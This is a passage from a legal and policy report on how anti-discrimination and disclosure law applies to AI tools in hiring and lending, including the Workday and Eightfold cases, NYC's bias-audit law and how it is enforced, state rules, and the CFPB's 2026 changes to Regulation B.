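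Title VII covers employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday argued that it was none of these, only a software supplier. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, because it didn't find workers for employers. But she held that it could be their agent, because Mobley had alleged that employers let its software decide which applicants to reject and which to advance, a job traditionally done by their own staff. On that theory, a vendor could be an agent if its software recommends whom to reject, but not if it only supplies a spreadsheet. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and let the disparate impact claims continue.

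On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary certification to the age claim, which allows other people who seem to be in a similar position to join a collective action. The collective covered applicants aged 40 or over whom the platform had not recommended since 24 September 2020. Workday had told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period, but Lin did not accept the size of the group as a reason to keep people from learning about the case. In July 2025 she extended the collective to applicants processed with HiredScore, an AI product that Workday had bought. Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and can ask the court to break up the collective after both sides have exchanged evidence.

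Workday also argued against Mobley's age claim that the disparate impact provision of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects employees but not job applicants. Lin rejected that argument in 2026. Two federal appeals courts have read the provision Workday's way, but their rulings do not bind judges in California. The act gives defendants an easier defence than Title VII does, because they can win by showing that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. None of these rulings decided whether Workday's software puts older applicants at a disadvantage.

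Under the agent theory, vendors may have to defend the tool in court themselves, in a case that draws on evidence from many customers. An employer with a few hundred applicants might be unable to distinguish a four-point gap from chance, but a vendor with millions of applications could measure it precisely, and so could a plaintiff who obtained the vendor's records. Vendors therefore have the best data for a bias audit and a strong reason to do one. Before buying, an employer should ask for the audit results by group and for the right to obtain its own applicants' data later.

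### Kistler v. Eightfold

In January 2026 Erin Kistler and another job applicant sued Eightfold in a California state court on a claim that does not require them to show any difference between groups. They argue that the company's scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers reports on a person's character and habits for employment as well as credit. If they are right, an employer must tell applicants about the report, get their permission, and show them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants could then dispute mistakes with Eightfold. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar view of algorithmic hiring scores in 2024 but withdrew its guidance in May 2025. Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide. The outcome may depend largely on whether Eightfold assembles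 information about applicants from other sources or only processes each employer's own files. The theory would help an applicant whom a model has credited with someone else's job history, a mistake that bias audits are not designed to find.

### State duties compared

State and city rules differ mainly in whether they require evidence about the tool or information for the applicant.

| Rules | Bias audit | Risk assessment | Notice | Human review |
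|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (federal) | Not required, but useful in a defence | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| New York City | Yearly and independent | Not required | Before use | Not required |
| Illinois | Not required | Not required | Required | Not required |
| California, civil rights | Not required, but testing counts as evidence | Not required | Not required | Not required |
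| California, privacy | Not required | Required | Before use, from 2027 | An appeal can replace the right to opt out |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Not required | Not required | That the tool is in use, and again after a rejection | On request after a rejection |

### Liability for unequal effects in Illinois and California

Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. An employer may not use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion or other listed decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even unintentionally. The amendments also forbid using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. An employer can reduce the risk of a model doing this by removing addresses from résumés first, though a school or local employer listed on a résumé may still reveal where the applicant lives.

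Employers in Illinois must also give notice that they use AI for these purposes. The statute refers to notice to employees, but the purposes include recruitment and hiring, so employers would be unwise to leave applicants out. The law does not require an audit, but a rejected applicant can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and later sue. An employer that has never measured its tool's effects would then have to start doing so during the dispute.

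Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems that make employment decisions or help people make them. Under the regulations, anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant evidence in a claim or a defence. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it.

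Bias testing can hurt an employer's defense as well as help it. A current audit of the tool the employer uses, followed by a change of cutoff for all applicants, is good evidence of care. If an audit found an impact ratio of 0.6 and the employer did nothing, the applicant's lawyer would want to use that audit as evidence. A clean audit doesn't guarantee that the employer will win. California's regulations also require employers to keep data from automated systems for four years, and their definition of an agent can include a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf. A California vendor may therefore face the argument from *Mobley* under state law as well.

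### California's risk assessments

The California Privacy Protection Agency requires a written risk assessment from businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring. Its regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2026, apply to companies that the state's privacy law covers, such as those with more than about $26.6 million in annual revenue, so many small employers are exempt. A business must do the assessment before starting a new use, and has until 31 December 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026. The assessment must describe the purpose, the personal data, the benefits, the possible harms (including discrimination) and the safeguards, and name the people who reviewed and approved it.

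The duty applies only if the technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The rules do not cover a tool if a reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An employer can claim this exemption without checking whether its recruiters have time for such a review, as is also the case under OPM's position on federal hiring.

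From 1 January 2027, covered businesses must also notify people before using such technology on them, explain on request how it reached a result and, in general, let them opt out. An employer doesn't have to offer the opt-out if applicants can appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision. Another exception covers tools used solely to assess a candidate's ability to do the job, if they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. The rules don't require an audit for this exception, but an employer that relied on it without a validation study and a comparison of results across groups would have trouble proving that it qualified.

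### Notice and review in Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run a risk management programme and complete impact assessments. The legislature delayed the act, then replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026 (Byte Back, 2026). It applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 and focuses on disclosure. An employer can comply with it without measuring whether its tool rejects one group more often than another, though other discrimination laws still apply.

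Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated technology "used to materially influence a consequential decision". As Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* notes, this can include ordinary scoring software that employers have used for years, as well as AI. Littler also reads the act as excluding applicants who live in other states. Relying on that reading seems risky for an employer filling a job in Colorado, because the act defines a consumer to include any individual whose opportunity "in Colorado is evaluated".

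According to Seyfarth, software is exempt if it only summarises information for human review and doesn't produce a score, ranking or prediction that influences the result. The exemption makes sense for software that only rearranges a file, but a language model's summary also determines which facts the recruiter sees.

The Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that explain "material influence" (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer sees that output before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output influenced the result. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A decision that went against the output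 also counts as evidence against the presumption.

In an example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees an AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but evidence of the interviews and the reading would probably rebut it. A manager who hires the first person on a ranked list can't rebut it. A harder case is a recruiter who reads the top 50 files carefully and never opens the other 950. The employer might have excellent evidence of independent review for the 50, but it would have none for the 950.

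If the act covers the tool, the employer must give applicants clear and conspicuous notice that it uses the tool in the decision. It must also give each rejected applicant a disclosure within 30 days explaining the part the tool played. The employer has 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the applicant asks for human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. An employer that rejects 4,000 applicants and gets review requests from 2% of them would have to review 80 files without AI, so it needs to plan for that work before launch.

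Business groups objected that the test is too broad. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, argued that Colorado's threshold, which counts any factor that is more than trivial, is much lower than California's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) also calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different". A recruiter's use of a score could be covered in Denver, while the same use is exempt in Los Angeles. One clear advantage of the lower threshold is that an employer can't escape the rules just by having someone click "approve".

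In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The Attorney General's office had said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses came into compliance, and Crenshaw objected that such a statement doesn't bind the office later. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and a business normally gets 60 days to correct a violation. Applicants have no new right to sue. According to Mondaq, the act divides liability for discrimination between vendor and employer according to fault, and voids contract clauses that shift one party's liability to the other. A vendor's promise to cover an employer's losses may therefore protect the employer less than it seems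 to.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). According to Staney, a court order in that case puts enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules, and the adopted rules were not yet final in early December. The order does not change the effective date of 1 January 2027. Two weeks would be very little time to set up notices and train reviewers, and an employer that waited for the ruling would have no record of how its recruiters had made decisions in the meantime.

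## New York City's bias audit law and its record

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test of whether compulsory bias audits work. The city passed it in December 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The law forbids employers and employment agencies to use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year.

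### Audit, summary, notice and fines

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains it in a set of questions and answers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer must have a tool audited for bias before first using it, and again every year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, or link to one, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and each group's selection rate and impact ratio. A vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer breaks the law if no audit is done.

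Applicants who live in the city must get ten business days' notice that the employer will use the tool and of the qualifications or characteristics it will assess. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system that had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, objected in a public comment on DCWP's page for the draft rules, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. It feared that the wait would prolong staff shortages. An employer can mostly avoid the delay by putting one general notice on its careers page, because the ten days then run from that notice rather than from each job advertisement. However, applicants who arrive through another site may never see the notice.

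*Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes a right to opt out by requesting an alternative selection process. But DCWP's guidance mentions only instructions for requesting a reasonable accommodation under other laws, so an applicant who just prefers a human reader probably can't insist on one.

New York City's *§ 20-872 Penalties* sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without an audit is a separate violation, so a full year without one could cost an employer up to $546,500. Each failure to notify an applicant is also a separate violation, so fines could reach about $1.5 million for every 1,000 applicants not notified. These sums would be serious for a large employer if the agency imposed them.

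### How an employer can conclude that its tool is exempt

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines the tools it covers fairly broadly. It applies to software derived from machine learning, statistics or AI that produces a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, which employers use "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explained those terms in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), after two drafts and two public hearings.

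According to DLA Piper's summary of the rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by people or based on other factors. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2022) objected that the first draft of the rules was narrower than the statute. Data & Society (2023), a research organisation, made the same objection to the second draft and warned that such details would "dramatically blunt" the law.

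An employer might give the AI score 40% of the weight, a recruiter's rating of the résumé another 40% and a questionnaire 20%. The AI score does not outweigh every other criterion, so the employer can conclude that it needs no audit. But if recruiters give nearly everyone seven out of ten and the questionnaire answers are similar, the AI score will almost entirely determine how candidates rank. The rule is based on the weights an employer assigns, but the AI score's effect on applicants also depends on how much scores on each criterion vary between candidates.

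Other employers may be wrong to think they are exempt. DCWP counts screening as an employment decision, even if people make the final choice. A recruiter who opens only the top-scoring files has rejected the rest on the score alone, which meets even the narrowest test in the rules. An employer could still describe this process as one in which "recruiters make all hiring decisions", and the employer doesn't have to register the tool or justify the exemption to anyone.

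The law covers jobs based at least part time at an office in the city, and fully remote jobs attached to such an office. It does not cover software that searches résumé databases or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific position. If such software is biased, it could keep a group out of the applicant pool, and an audit of the tool that later screens applicants would not detect this.

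### Whether the law covers a recruiter's chatbot

A recruiter can now paste forty résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and ask which five people to interview. DCWP's guidance, which dates from June 2023, doesn't mention this use. The law probably covers it if the recruiter rejects the other 35 people without reading their files, because the employer is then relying solely on the chatbot's recommendation. A recruiter who asks for summaries instead and reads every résumé has a good argument that the law doesn't apply.

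The statute exempts tools that neither support the decision nor materially affect people, such as spreadsheets, calculators and databases. The argument an employer could make that a chatbot is exempt as office software therefore seems weak.

A better argument for exempting a chatbot from the audit starts from DCWP's explanation of machine learning. The technique must generate a prediction or classification, which includes an assessment of a candidate's fit for a job, and identify inputs and their relative importance to make that prediction more accurate. A chatbot's developer may never have tried to improve its predictions of job fit. The wording leaves some room for this argument, though it would be strange if a tool were exempt because nobody had designed it for hiring.

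Even an employer that accepts that the law covers it would have trouble arranging the audit. Each recruiter may write a different prompt, and the employer may not know that recruiters are writing prompts at all. No other employer's records would show how the same prompt had performed. The auditor would have to build test cases, and the city sets almost no standards for them.

### What the audit has to contain

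An auditor is not independent if they work for the employer or vendor, have ever helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

The auditor must calculate results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The required results do not cover age or disability, a limit that Data & Society had also objected to. If a New York employer had audited the kind of software that Derek Mobley is suing Workday over, the required summary would have contained nothing about his claim of age discrimination.

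Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use. An employer may rely on data pooled from several employers if it contributed some of its own or is using the tool for the first time. The guidance sets no minimum contribution, and the employers need not have been hiring for similar jobs. A small law firm could therefore publish an audit based almost entirely on data about warehouse applicants. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data instead, and must explain where it came from. Auditors may not guess an applicant's race or sex from a name, so they leave anyone who declined to state it out of the calculation.

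Local Law 144 sets no passing score for a bias audit, and DCWP states that the law requires no particular action after one, although other discrimination laws still apply. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

### What researchers found

In the law's first months, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or less than 5%, and notices from 13. The share with audit reports is not a compliance rate, because the researchers could not see which employers used a covered tool, and some of the 373 without audit reports presumably used none. They called the result "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean either that the employer was breaking the law or that the law did not apply.

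*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the audits themselves. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours over 18 months searching careers pages, auditors' websites and search engines. They collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, published by 31 organisations up to early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers or auditors had overwritten an earlier audit by posting a new one at the same web address.

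Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In an earlier sample, Wright and colleagues found that 96% of published ratios were above 0.8, but they were counting individual ratios, not audits. Their sample had 386 ratios in 13 separate reports, or about 30 in each, so a report could easily contain one low ratio among many high ones. In the later study, all the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together.

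The high ratios may also be misleading, because race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues considered a worst case in which all the unknown applicants belonged to one group and the tool rejected them all. In that case, which they accept is unlikely, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

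About 16% of the reports used test data. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so their results did not reflect how the tool scores people. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate. Among the reports that used real data, several employers' audits of tools from the vendor HireVue contained many identical figures and appeared to come from the same pooled analysis. Someone applying to JetBlue or Pfizer could not tell from the posted audit how much of it concerned that company. For tools that give scores, the law requires auditors to count the applicants who score above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top 5%.

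Employers and vendors nevertheless described the results generously. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to carry out Local Law 144 audits for their company Eticas, which sells them. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they list the law's data requirements, choice of groups and metrics among the things other cities should improve.

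*Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, argues that an audit of the New York kind would have missed all five disparities it found between registration and hiring. Women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant gap, but shortlisting for mid-salary jobs had an impact ratio of 0.786. The criticism is a little unfair, because a New York auditor would examine the shortlisting tool's own output and not the whole path from registration to hiring. But New York allows the auditor to combine jobs at every salary level, so a gap confined to one level could easily disappear in the overall figures.

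### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit, report 2024-N-6, which concluded that DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 was "ineffective".

DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, though nobody has ruled on them. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and conducted the HireVue ones. The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published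 audits, so all of them had visibly tried to comply. The comparison is good evidence that DCWP overlooked faults in published audits, but it can't show how many employers failed to publish an audit when they should have.

DCWP relied on complaints to find those employers, and it received few. When the state's auditors called the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Most applicants wouldn't call at all, because a person who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that a tool was involved.

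Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources from the administration that passed the law, and took an "education-first approach". The city's technology office had relevant expertise, but the Comptroller found that DCWP had not consulted it when judging possible violations.

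DCWP said in its reply to the audit that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to create a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the state's auditors had found. An employer that uses a covered tool, publishes nothing and attracts no complaints would therefore remain fairly safe from enforcement.

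### The city's enforcement in 2026

Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and put Sam Levine in charge of DCWP. Levine had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The agency's first priorities were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026).

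AI received more attention in the autumn. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. Law firm WilmerHale's November advice, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), tells companies to inventory their automated hiring tools and notes that DCWP has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division. These new resources remove part of the agency's earlier excuse.

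So far there is little sign of it in the enforcement of Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. In August 2026 the city's official page on the law, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still listed the 2023 rule and guidance and showed no rule change or penalty, though DCWP may have fined employers without posting it there.

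### Why employers have published so few audits

There are at least five explanations, and they would call for different remedies.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see if it were right |
|---|---|
| The definition is too narrow | Inspectors find many tools in use but few that meet the definition; a broader rule produces more audits |
| Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered | Employers that use the same tool in the same way reach different conclusions |
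| Enforcement is weak | Employers let their audits lapse; publication rises sharply after the first fines |
| Employers fear creating evidence | Employers test their tools privately and publish mainly flattering results |
| Employers have stopped using the tools | Inspectors find few tools; vendors lose customers in the city |

The evidence for weak enforcement is the most direct. Besides the Comptroller's findings, Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, even though the law requires an audit every year. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the tool or made the new report hard to find, but one would expect lapses if nobody checks for compliance.

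Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, blamed employers' wide discretion and told SHRM that the law was "absolutely toothless". DCWP could fairly easily check how employers use that discretion. It could ask a large vendor for a list of customers that hire in the city, compare the list with the published audits, and ask employers without a published audit how they use the scores. The answers would also show how many employers are exempt because of the narrow definition and how many only assume they are.

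Employers may fear creating evidence against themselves, since a low ratio could help a rejected applicant in court. DLA Piper advises employers to consider having outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which can keep the review confidential in a lawsuit. But more than half of the published audits contain a ratio below 0.8, which would be surprising if employers published only flattering ones. Fear may still deter employers with much worse results from publishing, and there is no way to tell from the published audits how many such employers there are.

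Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) offers the explanation most favorable to employers, that the law made some of them more cautious about the tools. An employer that gave up a tool rather than audit it has complied, but counting published audits would not distinguish it from one that ignored the law.

Weak enforcement probably matters most, because the other explanations can't be tested while it persists. A broader definition would add few audits if employers could still decide, unchallenged, that it did not apply to them.

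### The case for keeping the law

Still, the flaws in the audits are on record largely because the law required employers to publish the results. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors and 22 vendors in the published reports and turned the data into a public dataset that other researchers can use. The duty to report applicants of unknown race or sex also let outsiders see how fragile many of the ratios were.

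Publication also helps applicants who might sue under Title VII. If the company complies with the law, applicants can look up at least some of a tool's pass rates by group before going to court, although pooled data may reveal little about that employer. The state laws in Illinois, California and Colorado don't give applicants as much information.

Most of the defects also have simple remedies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive of audits, a standard machine-readable format, and a rule against overwriting old reports. The city could also require each employer's own results alongside the pooled ones, add age and disability to the categories audited, and forbid random scores as test data. Adding disability would be the hardest of these changes because many applicants are reluctant to disclose a disability to an employer. These changes would do little about employers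 that publish nothing, unless DCWP starts looking for them.

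## What lenders must show

No US law requires lenders to publish a bias audit of their underwriting software, though New York City requires one for hiring tools. But an applicant can demand the reasons for a refusal, a bank examiner may ask how the bank checked its model, and a court or state attorney general may ask why one group does worse than another. In 2026 federal regulators weakened the rules on checking models and some of the rules on differences between groups. They did not change the duty to give reasons, which language models have particular trouble meeting.

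### The effects test and its removal

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the use of consumer credit rights. The act covers business and consumer loans. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, stated from 1977 that Congress had intended an "effects test", its term for disparate impact. If a neutral practice hurt one group more than others, the lender might have to show that the practice met a legitimate business need and that no less unequal alternative could reasonably meet that need as well.

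The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over the regulation in 2011, removed the test in a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective on 21 July. The regulation now states that the act does not provide for it. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues mainly from the statute's wording. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's mindset, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA forbids a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race or another protected trait, and the bureau reads those words as not referring to effects.

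The old regulation relied on committee reports. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices, and named *Griggs* as a guide. The bureau doesn't dispute that the report said so, but gives it less weight than the statute's text. It also worries that lenders who fear liability will consider race when they set their policies, or avoid new methods because they can't predict the effect on each group.

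Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The critics' best textual argument relies on a different section of the Fair Housing Act, which forbids lenders to "discriminate against any person" in making home loans because of race. That section contains no phrase about effects, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact too, and ECOA's wording is very similar. The bureau replies that the Court barely explained this part of its decision and relied on a 1979 case in which a similar phrase stood beside one about effects, while ECOA has no such phrase nearby. That distinction is fair, but a judge would have to accept reading nearly the same words differently for mortgages and car loans.

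Critics also cite ECOA's clause on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional, suggesting that some violations are not. This supports disparate-impact claims less than it seems to, because a loan officer can treat people differently by race without meaning to, and that would be disparate treatment. The Ninth Circuit has held that ECOA covers disparate impact, while the D.C. and Sixth Circuits have assumed so without deciding.

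Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington in May 2026. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), the alliance argues that the rule contradicts the statute, that the bureau skipped required steps such as a small-business panel, and that the bureau's acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. The alliance did not ask the court to halt the rule temporarily. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued in federal district court in Boston on 29 October, according to Rouzer's announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Both cases were then pending, and the rule was in force.

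A judge may not follow the bureau in the meantime. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies. However, ECOA protects a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that relied on the rule and stopped testing its model would probably invoke that protection, which would not apply to claims under other laws.

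### What ECOA still forbids

ECOA still prohibits disparate treatment. The new commentary also covers neutral criteria that work as proxies for a protected trait, but only if the lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on that trait.

This makes it very important how a language model produces a gap. Suppose a model reads the names on loan files and recommends worse terms for applicants with names common among black Americans. Nobody at the bank intended this, but the bank has treated people differently because of a cue to race. Under the longstanding commentary on Regulation B, disparate treatment is illegal with or without conscious intent. Suppose instead that the bank removes the names and the model marks down applicants who attended certain colleges, most of whose students are black. Under the new rule, that is lawful unless the bank meant to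 disadvantage black applicants.

If the bank discovers the second pattern and keeps the model anyway, its knowledge of the effect is usually not enough to show intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a 1979 case on veterans' preferences, the Supreme Court held that intent requires a decision-maker to act at least partly "because of" the effect on a group, and not merely in spite of it. That was a constitutional case, but courts often apply the same idea to statutes. A bank that kept the model for its accuracy would have a good defence under the federal rule, but a much weaker position under the laws below.

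### Home loans

The Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy, improve or maintain a home and loans secured by one, including refinancing and home equity loans. Plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under the Act because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities*, and the CFPB can't change that by amending Regulation B. The Court requires them to show that a particular policy caused the disparity, and a statistical difference alone is not enough.

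The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has had regulations on these claims since 2013. It replaced them in 2020 and later reinstated the original standard. On 14 January 2026 it proposed to repeal them and leave the matter to the courts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). News coverage since the summer has not reported a final rule. A repeal would leave the Supreme Court's decision in place, but lenders and borrowers would no longer have a settled rule on who has to prove what.

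The Fair Housing Act also differs from ECOA in covering disability and family status but not age or marital status. If a mortgage model approved older applicants less often because of a neutral criterion, those applicants would have no disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, and the CFPB's rule denies them one under ECOA.

Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog by industry lawyers who support the CFPB's rule, predicts that the rule will matter most for credit cards, car finance, personal loans and some business credit. It warns lenders operating in several states that much of the risk now comes from state law.

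### State law, New Jersey's rule and the Earnest settlement

Nearly every state has some law against credit discrimination, and NCLC counts those of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the strong ones. New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders that practices with unequal effects may break state law. In September 2026, fourteen attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including those on lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

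New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted the most detailed rule on 15 December 2025. It covers employment, housing and home lending, and state officials have said its provisions on automated tools apply to lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents more than 2,000 real estate finance companies, sued in federal court on 3 September 2026 to block it. According to Romero (2026), *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association says the rule lets a challenger rely on national or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants, without showing that the gap between groups is large or statistically meaningful. The association also says the rule requires home lenders to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. No judge had ruled when Romero wrote, the day after the filing.

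If the association describes that last point correctly, lenders that use language models have the most reason to worry about it. A traditional scorecard has a limited number of sensible variants, but every rewording of a language model's prompt creates another. A lender can hardly prove that no other wording would have produced a smaller gap, though it could at least keep a record of the wordings it tried.

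The association argues that the safest way to comply is to make decisions with race in mind, which federal law forbids. It claims that the rule violates equal protection and that federal law overrides it. ECOA generally allows stricter state laws, so the second claim depends on showing that lenders can't obey both the rule and federal law. A lender that picks the model with the smaller gap and applies it to everyone never considers an individual applicant's race. But it chooses the model partly for its racial results, and the CFPB has a similar concern about lenders' policies. The courts haven't settled whether choosing a model this way is lawful.

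Massachusetts has already applied state law to an AI underwriting model. In July 2025 its attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that this put black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in approvals and loan terms. It also alleged that Earnest automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card, never tested its models for disparate impact, and sent some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal. The settlement does not prove these allegations, but it requires Earnest to adopt written policies for its models and to test them for unfair results.

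The influence of an applicant's college would be harder to find in a language model than it was in Earnest's model, which was not a language model. An engineer had to put the college default rate into Earnest's model, so an investigator could find it there. A language model that reads "Howard University" in a file may draw on whatever its training text associated with the name, and no list of variables will show this. The lender can remove the college from the file, or change it and see whether the recommendation changes.

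### Giving specific reasons for a refusal

Under Regulation B, a lender must normally tell an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state the reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender may not simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. NCLC confirms that the 2026 rule did not change this part of the regulation.

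A lender that uses a scorecard can report the items on which the applicant lost the most points. A language model's written reasons may sound as specific, but as with résumés, they may not describe what affected the recommendation.

Suppose a lender's model recommends refusal and gives the reason as "insufficient length of employment". The lender changes the file to show ten years in the same job, and the model still recommends refusal. The lender then restores the original employment record and removes two overdrafts from March, and the model recommends approval. The stated reason was wrong, and a notice that repeated it would probably break the rule. It would also harm the applicant, who might wait years to reapply when a few months without an overdraft would have been enough.

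A lender can check the reason for a refusal cheaply by changing the facts in the file one at a time. At the prices Anzenberg and colleagues reported for scoring résumés, at most about two cents each, testing 30 facts would cost around 60 cents. A loan file can be longer and cost more, but interpreting the results is the larger difficulty. The model may recommend refusal because of two facts in combination, so that changing either one alone doesn't change the answer, or it may give different answers to the same file on different runs. A lender that can't find a stable reason for a refusal shouldn't send the applicant one, and it probably shouldn't refuse on the model's recommendation either.

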